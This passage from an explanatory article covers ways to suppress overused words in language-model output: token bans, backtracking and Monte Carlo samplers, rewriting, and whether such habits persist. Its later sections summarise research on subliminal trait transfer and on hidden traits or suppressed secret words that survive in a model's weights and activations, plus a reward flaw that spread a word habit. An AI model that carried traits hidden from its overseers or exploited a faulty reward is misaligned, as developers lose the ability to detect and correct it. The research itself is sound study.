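### What makes the damage worse

A longer ban list can distort more of the output. Suppose a word has a 0.01% chance of appearing at each step. It would appear in about 7% of 700-token answers, so banning it can change at most about 7% of answers. A hundred such words have a combined chance of 1% per step. At least one of them would appear in 99.9% of answers, so banning them all could change almost every answer. Banning even a few common words has the same effect, and grammar often allows no substitute for them. The later comparison with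 retraining includes a case in which writing quality collapsed under long ban lists.

A ban also distorts the output more when the banned strings share an opening. Melcer and colleagues simulated a model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. Banning AAA and AAC distorted the output almost three times as much as banning AAA and CCC. When they banned every string that starts with A except AAC, masking should have produced AAC a third of the time, although its probability would be one in nineteen if all the allowed strings stayed equally likely. Banning near-synonyms such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" is a similar case, since the same few words tend to lead up to all of them.

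A ban does the most damage where the model is nearly certain of the banned word. Melcer and colleagues give an example with two letters, A and B. Either is equally likely to come first, but after an A, the next letter is A with a probability of 99.99%. If AA is banned, every text that starts with A must continue with B, so half of all texts are AB, a string to which the model gave a probability of 0.005%.

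Low temperature makes such traps more common because the model uses its most likely opening more often. In the earlier example, the probability of the "sneaky little" opening rises from 80% to 94% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 100% at zero. Once the ban has taken effect, however, a low temperature helps because the sampler favors the best remaining tokens. A high temperature can produce nonsense at that point because it makes poorer tokens more likely.

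A ban is especially likely to corrupt names because they have no synonyms. In Melcer and colleagues' vowel test, the history of artificial intelligence written without the letter "a" lists a pioneer called "W. Ross Quilp", presumably in place of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics. A reader who doesn't know the field would think Quilp was a real person.

The same text shows how errors build up. It starts out readable, soon reaches "investiging computionl modeles", and a few lines later hardly contains an intact word. A model that has just written garbled text is more likely to continue with garbled text, much as one "wait" leads to another. Human raters gave texts written under the vowel bans an average of 3.56 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.68 for texts from the same model without a ban. Each average covers only 25 texts, and the scores varied widely.

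A ban also fails when the user asks for the banned word. In the forum thread about "online", another developer asked GPT-4o to say "Hello World" and banned both tokens of the phrase. The model answered "hello, world!" in lower case. When the developer banned those tokens too, the model wrote "Hello World" again, with extra spaces. The developer's token list for that last answer includes the banned " World" token, probably because the developer ran the finished text through the tokenizer. If the ban worked, the model must have built the word from smaller tokens.

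### When the damage is negligible

A ban does little harm if the model would rarely use the word and has good alternatives when it would. Melcer and colleagues tested this with code, by blocking calls to functions that don't exist. StarCoder2, an open model for programming, solved 30.8% of the tasks at the first attempt with the block and 30.6% without it. In about four-fifths of the tasks, none of the methods they compared changed the output.

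In the remaining fifth, the block raised the success rate only from 21.4% to 22.1%, while a sampler that starts again after each error reached 26.1%. By the time the block stops a call to a nonexistent function, the code before the call may already depend on that function.

A moderate bias also does less damage than a full ban, because it still allows the word where the model gives it a very high probability. The rule described earlier, which blocks "wait" only when its probability is below about 30%, is safe for a similar reason, since each block raises another token's probability by a factor of at most about 1.4. A positive bias can also be too strong. When An and colleagues steered text toward a chosen reading level, accuracy peaked at a bias of 1.5 and fell beyond it.

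Anyone who runs the sampler can also see the total probability of the banned words at every step, before the software removes it. They could log the steps where it exceeds, say, 90%, and check the sentences where those steps occur, which are the most likely to be damaged, instead of reading every answer.

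## Can better sampling remove a phrase without the damage?

A token ban must act before it is clear whether the banned phrase will appear, so a ban on "catatonic" also blocks "cat". A backtracking sampler lets the model finish the phrase, then returns to where the phrase began and chooses again. This avoids blocking harmless words but leaves the text before the phrase unchanged. Other methods can change that text too, but they require more computation.

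### How the Antislop sampler works

Paech and colleagues built the Antislop sampler to remove overused words and phrases from fiction. It stores each token along with the probabilities the model gave at that position, and it searches the growing text for banned phrases. When it finds one, it returns to the phrase's first token and lowers that token's probability:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

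The ban strength $s$ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which divides the probability by ten billion. This has the same effect as a logit bias of about $-23s$, so a strength of 0.2 corresponds to a bias of −4.6. An ordinary bias applies at every step, but this one applies only where a banned phrase began. If the model has written the banned word "catatonic", the sampler makes "cat" less likely only at that position.

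The sampler then draws again, using a filter called min-p that removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With min-p at 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 6% if the top token has 60%, but only 0.5% if the top token has 5%. The filter therefore allows more alternatives when many words are plausible than when one is much more likely than the rest.

Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the ban list, with $s$ at 0.2 and min-p at 0.1. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005, and writes "The art of Tapestry". The sampler goes back and reduces the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" now has about 5% of the probability of "Tapestry", still below the 10% that min-p requires. "Tapestry" is the only candidate left, so the sampler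 writes it again and ignores this occurrence from then on to prevent an endless loop.

This is a soft ban whose strength depends on the two settings. Let $r$ be the banned token's original probability divided by that of the best alternative, and $\mu$ the min-p fraction. The banned token is the only candidate if $r$ is above $10^{10s}/\mu$, and it is excluded if $r$ is below $\mu \cdot 10^{10s}$. Between these limits, the sampler can choose either token.

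| Ban strength (min-p at 0.1) | Banned token drops out if $r$ is below | Banned token is the only candidate if $r$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 billion | 100 billion |

In the tapestry example, $r$ is 1,980. At a strength of 0.4, "Mural" would therefore become eligible for sampling and be chosen about five times out of six, which would start an essay on tapestries with the wrong word.

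The sampler compares text instead of token numbers, so it needs no list of token variants. In Paech and colleagues' software, a ban ignores capitalization and matches only whole words, so "cat" does not match "cation". A ban on "goblin" would therefore not match "goblins", so the list still has to include plurals.

When the sampler finds no acceptable replacement, the software leaves the banned phrase in the text by default. A stricter setting switches off temperature, min-p and the other filters one by one until the sampler finds a replacement or runs out of candidates. This removes more phrases but readmits the poor candidates that the filters are meant to exclude.

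### Banning a sentence pattern

"It's not X, it's Y" has no fixed wording, so a list of phrases can't cover it. Paech and colleagues wrote five regular expressions for it and similar constructions. One roughly matches "not just" or a contraction such as "isn't", followed by up to 100 characters, a punctuation mark such as a period or semicolon, and then "it", "they" or "you". The expressions skip many exceptions, such as "not" followed by a unit of time.

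When an expression matches, the sampler goes back to the word that opens the pattern, such as "not" or "isn't", and draws again from the stored probabilities. It therefore discards both halves of the contrast. A token ban couldn't do this without blocking "not" everywhere.

In a test with qwen3-4b, a small model that overuses the construction, the ban reduced the construction's frequency to zero. However, the count includes only wordings that the expressions match.

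### Availability and speed

Paech and colleagues tested whether a model could still use a banned phrase on request by asking it for a 500-word story that used the phrase exactly three times. At a ban strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories and still let the model use them on request. This fits the limits in the table, because a model copying a phrase from its instructions can give the next token a probability close to 1. A logit bias of −100 would block the phrase in both cases.

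The sampler is slow because it throws away text it has already generated, sometimes hundreds of times in one story. On a single Nvidia H100, a data center chip, banning 1,000 phrases reduced the number of tokens per second by 69%, so the same amount of text took about 3 times as long. Banning 8,000 phrases reduced it by 96%, so the text took about 25 times as long.

Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users need such long lists. The version they measured also generates text in chunks and checks for banned phrases only after each chunk, which wastes more tokens than checking after every token. A short list should add far less overhead. If a model would use "goblin" in 3% of its answers, the sampler would have to backtrack in only about 3% of them.

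Access is a bigger obstacle than speed for many developers. The chunked version works through an API, but the API must continue a half-finished text and return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which rules out GPT-6 with reasoning on. The sampler is therefore mainly an option for open-weight models.

### String bans in programs for local models

Some programs for running models at home have similar features. ExLlamaV2 accepts a list of banned strings, and its documentation shows a ban on "make it drink" after the prompt "You can lead a horse to water". According to Paech and colleagues, ExLlamaV2 backtracks much as their sampler does but always bans the string outright.

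KoboldCpp added phrase banning in October 2024, in a release nicknamed the "shivers down your spine edition". The feature accepted up to 48 phrases at the time and ignored capitalization. The program delays text slightly so that it can go back and replace a banned phrase before the user sees it. The length of the delay depends on the longest banned phrase.

A ban list written for one of these programs can do harm in other software. Sukino, who publishes a list of clichés for role-playing stories, warns that other programs and online APIs can ban only single tokens and that using the list there "will break the model".

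### XTC and DRY

Two other samplers often come up in discussions of clichés, though neither uses a list of banned words. One is XTC, short for "Exclude Top Choices", which removes the model's most likely tokens. When at least two tokens are above a probability threshold, such as 10%, XTC can remove all but the least likely of them. It does this at only some of these positions, typically half.

p-e-w (2024), in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)*, introduced the method with the example "shivers down her", where "spine" might have a probability of 71% and "back" 12%. XTC removes "spine", although p-e-w admits that "back" may be just as bad. In a sample story, the model named its kingdom "Eldrida" instead of "Eldoria", a name that language models use very often.

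In the earlier bug report, "goblin" had a probability of 40%, "gremlin" 25% and "mistake" 15%. With a threshold of 12%, XTC would remove "goblin" and "gremlin" and keep "mistake", without needing a list of banned words. If a user asks for the singular of "goblins", only one token passes the threshold, so XTC removes nothing.

But XTC can also make a habit worse. If "mistake" has a probability of 50%, "typo" 20% and "goblin" 13%, XTC removes the first two and raises "goblin" to 43%. Paech and colleagues point out that a model's most likely tokens are not necessarily the ones it overuses.

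In *XTC* (Weidmann and Roush, 2026), 150 human raters judged text written with the sampler more creative in 62.3% of comparisons. A Llama model's score for following instructions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of its usual level. Some early users had worse results, including one who reported frequent mistakes such as "He got out of the car and drove off". p-e-w attributed these mistakes to models that give several tokens similar probabilities.

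DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") targets loops by penalizing any token that would continue a word-for-word repeat of earlier text (*Don't Repeat Yourself*, 2026). It can stop a story from repeating a sentence, but like the repetition penalties described earlier, it doesn't take other answers into account.

### The sentence before the phrase

For a single-token word, a full-strength backtracking ban does almost the same thing as a token ban. Both remove the word from the candidates at one position, and the sampler picks from the rest. If the model has written "The culprit is a sneaky little goblin", the backtracking sampler returns to the position after "little", and the sentence still has to name something small and sneaky.

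In the customer-service summary, a full-strength ban would likewise make "онлайн" the most likely replacement for "online". At a strength of 0.2, with the probabilities assumed earlier, "онлайн" would fail the min-p test and "online" would stay, so the soft ban would prevent the damage by allowing the word it was meant to remove.

Backtracking helps more with long phrases because it discards more text. A ban on "a sneaky little goblin" would take the sampler back to "a", early enough for the model to describe the bug plainly. But the developer has to guess which words will lead up to "goblin", and the model can vary them. Redrawing the whole sentence from the model's original probabilities until it contains no banned word would remove any lead-in within that sentence. Doing the same with whole texts produces the ideal distribution described earlier.

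### Redrawing the whole text

Discarding every text that contains a banned word and sampling again until one is clean takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, where $Z$ is the share of clean texts. If a model uses "goblin" in 3% of its answers, the average is 1.03 attempts. In the bug example, where 28% of texts were clean, it is 3.6. With the earlier list of a hundred words that each had a 0.01% chance per token, a clean 700-token answer would take more than a thousand attempts.

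The software can stop an attempt as soon as a banned word appears, which saves time without affecting the result. The method needs only the model's text, so it also works with commercial reasoning models whose logits developers can't change. But the user has to wait until a complete answer passes the check, because an answer already on the screen can't be removed without the user noticing.

In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed number of attempts on a task where a Llama model had to write JSON in a given structure. A single unrestricted attempt was valid 68.3% of the time and took 2.4 seconds. Generating ten texts in parallel and discarding those that failed the check raised the rate to 84.5% and took 6.2 seconds.

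### Many drafts at once

Redrawing wastes a lot of work when clean texts are rare. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the banned mass during generation to move effort toward better drafts. The model writes several drafts in parallel, and the software repeats three steps:

1. It adds a token to each draft, with banned tokens blocked.
2. It multiplies each draft's weight by $1 - m_t$, the share of probability that the ban left available at that step.
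3. It draws a new set of drafts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal again. This copies some drafts and drops others.

These weights cancel the error of a token ban, which divides by the same numbers.

Suppose eight of ten drafts begin "The culprit is a sneaky little" and two begin "The error comes from". The ban blocks 90% of the probability for the next word in the first group, so each of those drafts gets a weight of 0.1, while the other two keep a weight of 1. The groups' total weights are 0.8 and 2.0, so on average 29% of the next set of drafts comes from the first group and 71% from the second, which are exactly the ideal proportions.

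However, the third step can only copy drafts that have already been generated. If each draft has an 80% chance of the first opening, all ten will begin that way in about 11% of runs, and weighting them can't produce a different opening. Generating more drafts makes this less likely but takes more computing.

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Blocking tokens led to dead ends such as "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", because "mortg" is short enough but "mortgage" is not. With sequential Monte Carlo, the model wrote that the Fed "will buy $100B in debt per month" and continued in complete sentences. They say the method takes about as much computation as beam search, which also keeps several drafts.

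*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain on database queries with ten drafts. Accuracy was 55.9% when the software only blocked tokens that broke the grammar, and 59.7% when it also weighted the finished drafts. It rose to 62.0% when the software also checked column names and copied drafts along the way.

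They found that the gain from weighting was modest, and they suggest that the distortion may be smaller in code than in ordinary prose. Their extra checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model still has to write ten drafts to produce one answer.

### Checking fewer tokens

The second step requires the total probability of the allowed tokens. For a fixed list of banned tokens, this takes one subtraction. If the rule is a program, such as one that looks up each word in a dictionary of creatures, the software would have to run that program on every token in the vocabulary at every decoding step.

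Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with adaptive weighted rejection sampling. The software draws one token and checks only that one. If the rule forbids it, the software removes it and draws again from the rest. The accepted token has the same distribution as if the software had checked the whole vocabulary.

To estimate the allowed share, the software continues until it has accepted a second token, which it uses only for the estimate:

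$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1 - \psi_0}{n + 1}$$

Here $\psi_0$ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and $n$ is the number of rejections in both rounds.

Suppose the rule forbids only "goblin", which has a probability of 0.40, so the true allowed share is 0.60. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither round draws "goblin" | 36% | 1.0 |
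| Only the second round draws it | 24% | 0.5 |
| The first round draws it | 40% | 0.3 |

The average estimate is 0.60. A single estimate can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo only needs the estimates to be right on average.

The method usually checked two or three tokens per step. On a task where text had to fit a complicated pattern, it took 0.13 seconds per answer, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary, and was just as accurate. That comparison leaves out the weights. The next table shows the gains when Lipkin and colleagues added them, using five drafts and Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

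| Task | No constraint | Forbidden tokens blocked | Weighted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% (0.8 s) | 56.9% (1.1 s) | 60.8% (5.3 s) |
| JSON | 68.3% (2.4 s) | 78.1% (3.8 s) | 90.3% (10.5 s) |
| Describing a goal in a planning language | 3.2% (1.1 s) | 18.0% (0.8 s) | 52.8% (2.6 s) |
| Fitting a pattern | 57.0% (0.1 s) | 99.3% (0.1 s) | 99.0% (0.4 s) |

Weighted drafts took roughly three to five times as long as blocking alone. They helped most with the planning language, where drawing ten whole texts had reached only 20.5%. They did not help in the pattern task, because the check there already rejected every token that led to a dead end.

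As in the pattern task, a text with no banned words so far can always continue with some permitted word, so weighted drafts would not make a word ban more reliable. Their benefit would be better sentences, which these accuracy scores don't measure.

### Looking ahead with a small model

A sampler could avoid the "sneaky little" opening from the start if it were given $c$, the chance that the model will finish without a banned word. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presents Ctrl-G, a system that estimates this chance with a much simpler helper model.

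The helper is a hidden Markov model, which moves through a fixed set of hidden states and produces a token from each. The software expresses a rule as a finite-state automaton, like the character bans described earlier. Because the next hidden state depends only on the current one, the software can work backward from the end of the text and calculate, for every state, the probability that the rest will follow the rule. The sampler then multiplies the language model's probability for each token by this estimate, which replaces the exact $c$ in the earlier formula.

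In the bug example, the correct values of $c$ are 0.1 for the "sneaky little" opening and 1 for the plain one. If the helper estimated 0.3 for the first, that opening would appear in 55% of answers, compared with 80% under an ordinary ban and an ideal of 29%. Even a rough estimate can remove much of the distortion. A token that breaks the rule gets a probability of zero whatever the estimate.

Preparing the helper takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues generated 5 million texts with TULU2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used them to train a helper with 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters. The same helper works for any rule, but each language model needs its own. Each token also takes longer to generate as the automaton grows, so long ban lists are slower.

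In one test, Ctrl-G added text to stories under rules about the text's length and the phrases it had to include. It followed the rules every time. Its text both followed the rules and scored above 3 out of 5 with human raters in 92% of cases at the end of a story and 79% in the middle. GPT-4, which had the rules in its prompt, managed 56% and 24%. For each case, every system generated 128 candidates and kept the most probable, so these results took much more computation than generating a single answer.

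Zhang and colleagues mention banning words only as future work. A ban would need a helper that can predict which openings tend to lead to the word "goblin", and a model with 32,768 states may miss such connections. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) gives the helper more context by using the language model's internal state, which adds a nearly constant amount of computation per token. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) connects Ctrl-G to the server program vLLM, making Ctrl-G easier to use with current models.

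All of these methods need a rule that software can check. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that look-ahead for formal rules doesn't readily extend to properties such as style, which depend on the meaning of the whole text. For example, "no whimsical creatures in serious answers" is much harder to turn into an automaton than "no goblins."

### Rewriting the finished text

A simpler alternative is to let the model write without restrictions and then edit the result. Software searches the answer for unwanted words, has a language model rewrite the text without them, and checks again. dpup's *demdash* is a small program that does this for dashes. It instructs the model to use commas, parentheses, colons or periods instead, and makes up to three attempts. dpup calls it a joke, but it works as described.

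Unlike a sampler that works from left to right, an editing model can use the whole sentence when it rewrites. It can change "via an online chat" to "by chat", or replace a goblin metaphor along with the words that introduce it. Rewriting works with any model and needs no access to logits. Answers without a banned word need no rewriting, so removing a rare habit adds little computation on average. As with redrawing, the user can't read the answer while the model is writing it.

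The main risk is that the editor changes the meaning, as it does in dpup's own sample. The original describes moments "when an em dash does the work of a missing decision", and the editor replaced "an em dash" with "a parenthetical or colon". The original phrase contained only the words "em dash", with no actual dash to remove. The program's check didn't catch the change because it looks only for dashes.

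Sending only the affected sentences to the editor limits the damage, and a simple comparison of names and numbers can catch some errors. Changes like the one in dpup's sample are harder to find, because a person or another model has to compare the meaning of the two versions. The editor also has its own word habits, so its version has to go through the same ban list.

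## Does the habit stay in the model?

None of the methods described so far changes the model's weights, so the model computes the same logits for a given text with or without a ban. If the developer lifts the ban, the habit returns in the next answers. It also returns if someone runs the same open-weight model in another program, because the ban list is part of the server's settings.

Even while the ban is on, the habit can show up in outputs that the list doesn't cover. A list of English tokens doesn't stop a model from writing *duende*, a Spanish word for a goblin. In code, a comment or variable name can join a banned word to a slash or underscore, which may produce tokens that an ordinary list lacks. A model that works as an agent also writes tool calls, the structured requests it sends to other software, and a developer who checks only the final answer will miss a file named "goblin_fix"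 in one of those calls. Wu and colleagues recommend counting habits separately in a model's reasoning, final answers and tool calls, because we can learn little about the answers from a phrase that recurs in the reasoning.

### The banned mass as a measurement

A working ban keeps the banned words out of the output, but the probability the model gives them before they are blocked still shows how much of the habit remains. Developers who use vLLM can log this probability, because by default vLLM returns log-probabilities from before it blocks any "bad words".

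Such a log can show how often the habit would return without the ban. For each answer written under the ban, the developer multiplies together the shares of probability that the ban left available, $1 - m_t$, at every step. The average of this product over many answers estimates $Z$, the share of answers that would contain no banned word if the developer lifted the ban:

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\prod_t (1 - m_t)\Big]$$

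This works because the product cancels the division in the earlier formula for $q(x)$. That leaves the model's original probability $p(x)$, which sums to $Z$ over all clean texts.

In the earlier bug example, the product is 0.1 for the 80% of answers that begin with "The culprit is a sneaky little" and 1 for the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.28, so 72% of answers would mention a creature again if the ban were lifted.

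The estimate covers only the tokens on the list, and it is right on average only if the software makes no other change to the probabilities. With vLLM's default log, this means temperature has to be 1 and filters such as top_p have to be off. A developer can repeat the measurement for each new version of a model to see whether the ban is still necessary. If a commercial model returns no probabilities, the developer has to run a sample of prompts without the ban and count the banned words.

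A model's logits can reveal a suppressed word even when the model was trained not to say it. Researchers had trained models to play a guessing game without ever saying a secret word. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for tokens that training has made more likely, ranked "selfies" and "photographers" high for a model whose secret word was "smile". A ban hides less than that training did because it doesn't change the logits the model computes.

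### When the word is a symptom

If the only problem is the word itself, it hardly matters that the habit stays in the model's weights. For example, a shop that just wants to keep "delve" out of its product descriptions can ban the word at decoding time, because its customers see only the final text.

A word can also be the most visible part of a wider trait. Banning "goblin" would have left GPT-5.1's overfamiliar manner in place, much as reasoning models banned from writing "wait" kept checking their work. A model's manner can also affect its accuracy. In an experiment described by Wu and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have consequences, the models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than before. The warmer models also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness, though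 their scores on standard benchmarks held up.

Nobody has shown that GPT-5.1's overfamiliarity had such effects. But if a model does have this problem, people may notice its stock phrases of reassurance first, and banning those phrases would make the answers look better without making them more accurate.

OpenAI also found the cause by counting how often "goblin" appeared in the model's answers. If OpenAI had banned the word in ChatGPT in November 2025, the later rise that prompted its second analysis would not have shown up in the public product. The company could still have found the faulty reward in its training runs, but it would have had less reason to look. This is an inference, since OpenAI describes no such ban. A log of the probability the model gave the word before the ban was applied would still have shown the rise while hiding the word from users.

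### When outputs become training data

A ban can also affect later models, because AI companies train on text their models have written. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that may have spread the goblins. Training rewards a playful style, and some rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The word then appears more often in the model's rollouts, the answers it generates during training. When the company reuses rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model becomes even more likely to write the word.

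A ban in the public product doesn't affect this loop, because the rollouts are generated during training. A ban during the rollouts would keep "goblin" out of the fine-tuning examples, but the reward would still favor the playful style and might come to favor some other word. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of its training data.

Training a model on an earlier model's text does not by itself make a habit grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven exaggerated traits, such as superstitious optimism or a gloomy view of Nvidia's stock, then trained each generation on text from the one before. When the models learned from free-form documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. In a chat version of the experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples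 to instill it, but almost disappeared when they used 26. Where traits did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model ended up writing mostly lucky emoji.

Preference training was the exception. When Roe and colleagues kept training the same weights to prefer the model's recent answers over the original model's, traits grew reliably. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each round. This fits OpenAI's account, in which a reward starts the loop and reusing the model's answers in training adds to it.

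### Traits that pass through filtered data

Removing every goblin from the reused answers may not remove the trait either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

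1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

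The effect can be large. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls and used them as teachers. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal, while the teachers mentioned them in every answer. Students trained only on the teachers' numbers mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers. The researchers repeated the step, each time training a fresh copy of the original model on the previous student's numbers, and the tenth generation still mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers. These figures come from three chains of models, and the researchers picked two of the teachers because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter.

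A trait normally passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the owl preference Cloud and colleagues studied did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

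A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared base by a small change $\Delta$, and the student starts at the base. For a given text, let the matrix $J$ describe how much each of the model's outputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to $J^\top J \Delta$. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

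$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. With a different base, the same $\Delta$ would affect the outputs differently, and the argument would no longer hold.

### How reliable is the effect?

Later experiments showed that subliminal learning is easy to disrupt. Most of them use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the size of that addition and disappears when all the weights are trained. The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9%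 without it. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on two points in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They obtained the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, and also between models that didn't share a base, though it was much weaker there. With a shared base, students named the teacher's animal more readily than every untreated control in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

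Ordinary answers may also transmit more than number sequences do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as a chatbot's do.

A model can also keep a trait without using the words associated with it. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. But the students' internal activations, the numbers a model computes before its logits, were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test question. When the researchers added a student's shift to the activations of the untreated model, again without the system prompt, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers across the three chains.

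### Text written under a ban

A trait can pass to a student model more easily through text written under a ban than through subliminal learning. If a model banned from writing "goblin" writes "a sneaky little gremlin" in a bug report, the report still gives a student trained on it a plain example of the whimsical style. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that even training on number sequences can strengthen traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more than the teacher's trait itself.

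A token ban leaves the relative odds of the remaining tokens unchanged. Even if the ban covered every creature word and the answers looked entirely serious, any effect of the trait on the remaining tokens would still be in the text. Two experiments from October 2026 come close to testing whether such an effect is enough to pass on a trait.

In the first, Tang and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for bears and trained a student on the teacher's ten most likely next tokens at each position. They then removed 43 tokens for animal names from both models' logits before computing the probabilities, as a token ban does. A student with the same base as the teacher still picked up some of the preference, but far less than before, and a larger model picked up almost none. Most of the signal had therefore come through the animal names, although the researchers may have missed other tokens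 related to bears.

In the second, Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no ordinary text could teach. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answered unrelated questions. The researchers removed texts containing digits or words from the task, masked the same tokens in the teacher's probabilities and scaled up the rest. The predictions of a student model trained on those probabilities accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

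Training a student on the teacher's written text alone accounted for none of it. Someone who reuses a chatbot's answers usually has only the text. Simpler traits do pass through text, though. In another test by Dubiński and colleagues, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

Word frequencies alone may be enough to pass on some traits through training data. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in their training texts with a random one, keeping only how often the biased teacher used each number to begin a sequence. This preserved 40% to 92% of the trait's transfer in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models, which are several times larger. If a trait changes how often a model uses many ordinary words, banning one of them would leave the other altered frequencies in the data.

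Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, in which a model with a word habit writes under a ban, a second model trains on that text, and researchers check the second model for the wider trait. The evidence suggests that some of the trait would pass to the second model if the two share a base model, but it gives no good estimate of how much.

### Clean text can weaken a habit

Training on text written under a ban should at least make the banned word rarer. At each position, fine-tuning lowers the logit of every token that the text does not use there, in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The logits of the banned tokens therefore fall most where their total probability, the banned mass, is highest. When a model trains on its own unrestricted text, increases at the places where it wrote the word cancel these decreases on average. Text written under a ban never contains the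 word, so there are no increases to offset the decreases.

Research on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that let software recognize a model's text, supports this. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tested one that adds 2 to the logits of a fixed quarter of the vocabulary. Since only differences between logits matter, this is the same as subtracting 2 from the other three quarters. Llama 2 7B wrote 640,000 passages with the bias on, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. The copy then favored the same tokens with the bias off, and the pattern was about as easy to detect as in the original passages. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three watermarks also carried over to newly trained models.

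However, the learned bias disappeared when Gu and colleagues trained a watermarked model further on ordinary text. A word habit weakened by such a bias might likewise return if later training data contains the word often enough.

How thoroughly training on clean text removes a habit or ability also seems to depend on the model's starting weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate an English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When trained on Korean again, it relearned the language quickly. A student model that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Random starting weights still slowed relearning when the students imitated a bilingual model whose Korean the researchers had only suppressed.

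The comparison with a word ban is loose, because Korean is an ability rather than a style and the suppression was in the teacher's weights. The Korean result still fits the evidence on models that share a base. A new model trained from scratch on clean answers is more likely to lack the old trait than the old model fine-tuned on the same answers.

A developer who has already fine-tuned on such answers may want to know what other traits the model learned from them. Most defenses against subliminal learning require knowing the trait in advance. Egan and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and looking for a weight change shared by all the resulting models. They recovered animal preferences without specifying what to look for, and removing the shared change suppressed those preferences with almost no effect on the models' other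 work. But the method always finds some shared change, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to amplify the change and read the model's output to see whether it reflects one.

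## How does a ban compare with a rule in the prompt?

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the goblins to a faulty reward, so removing the reward came too late for that model. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company added a prompt rule to the instructions Codex gives the model. A prompt rule can describe what is unwanted in ordinary language, and the model reads it before it starts answering, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

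### The goblin rule

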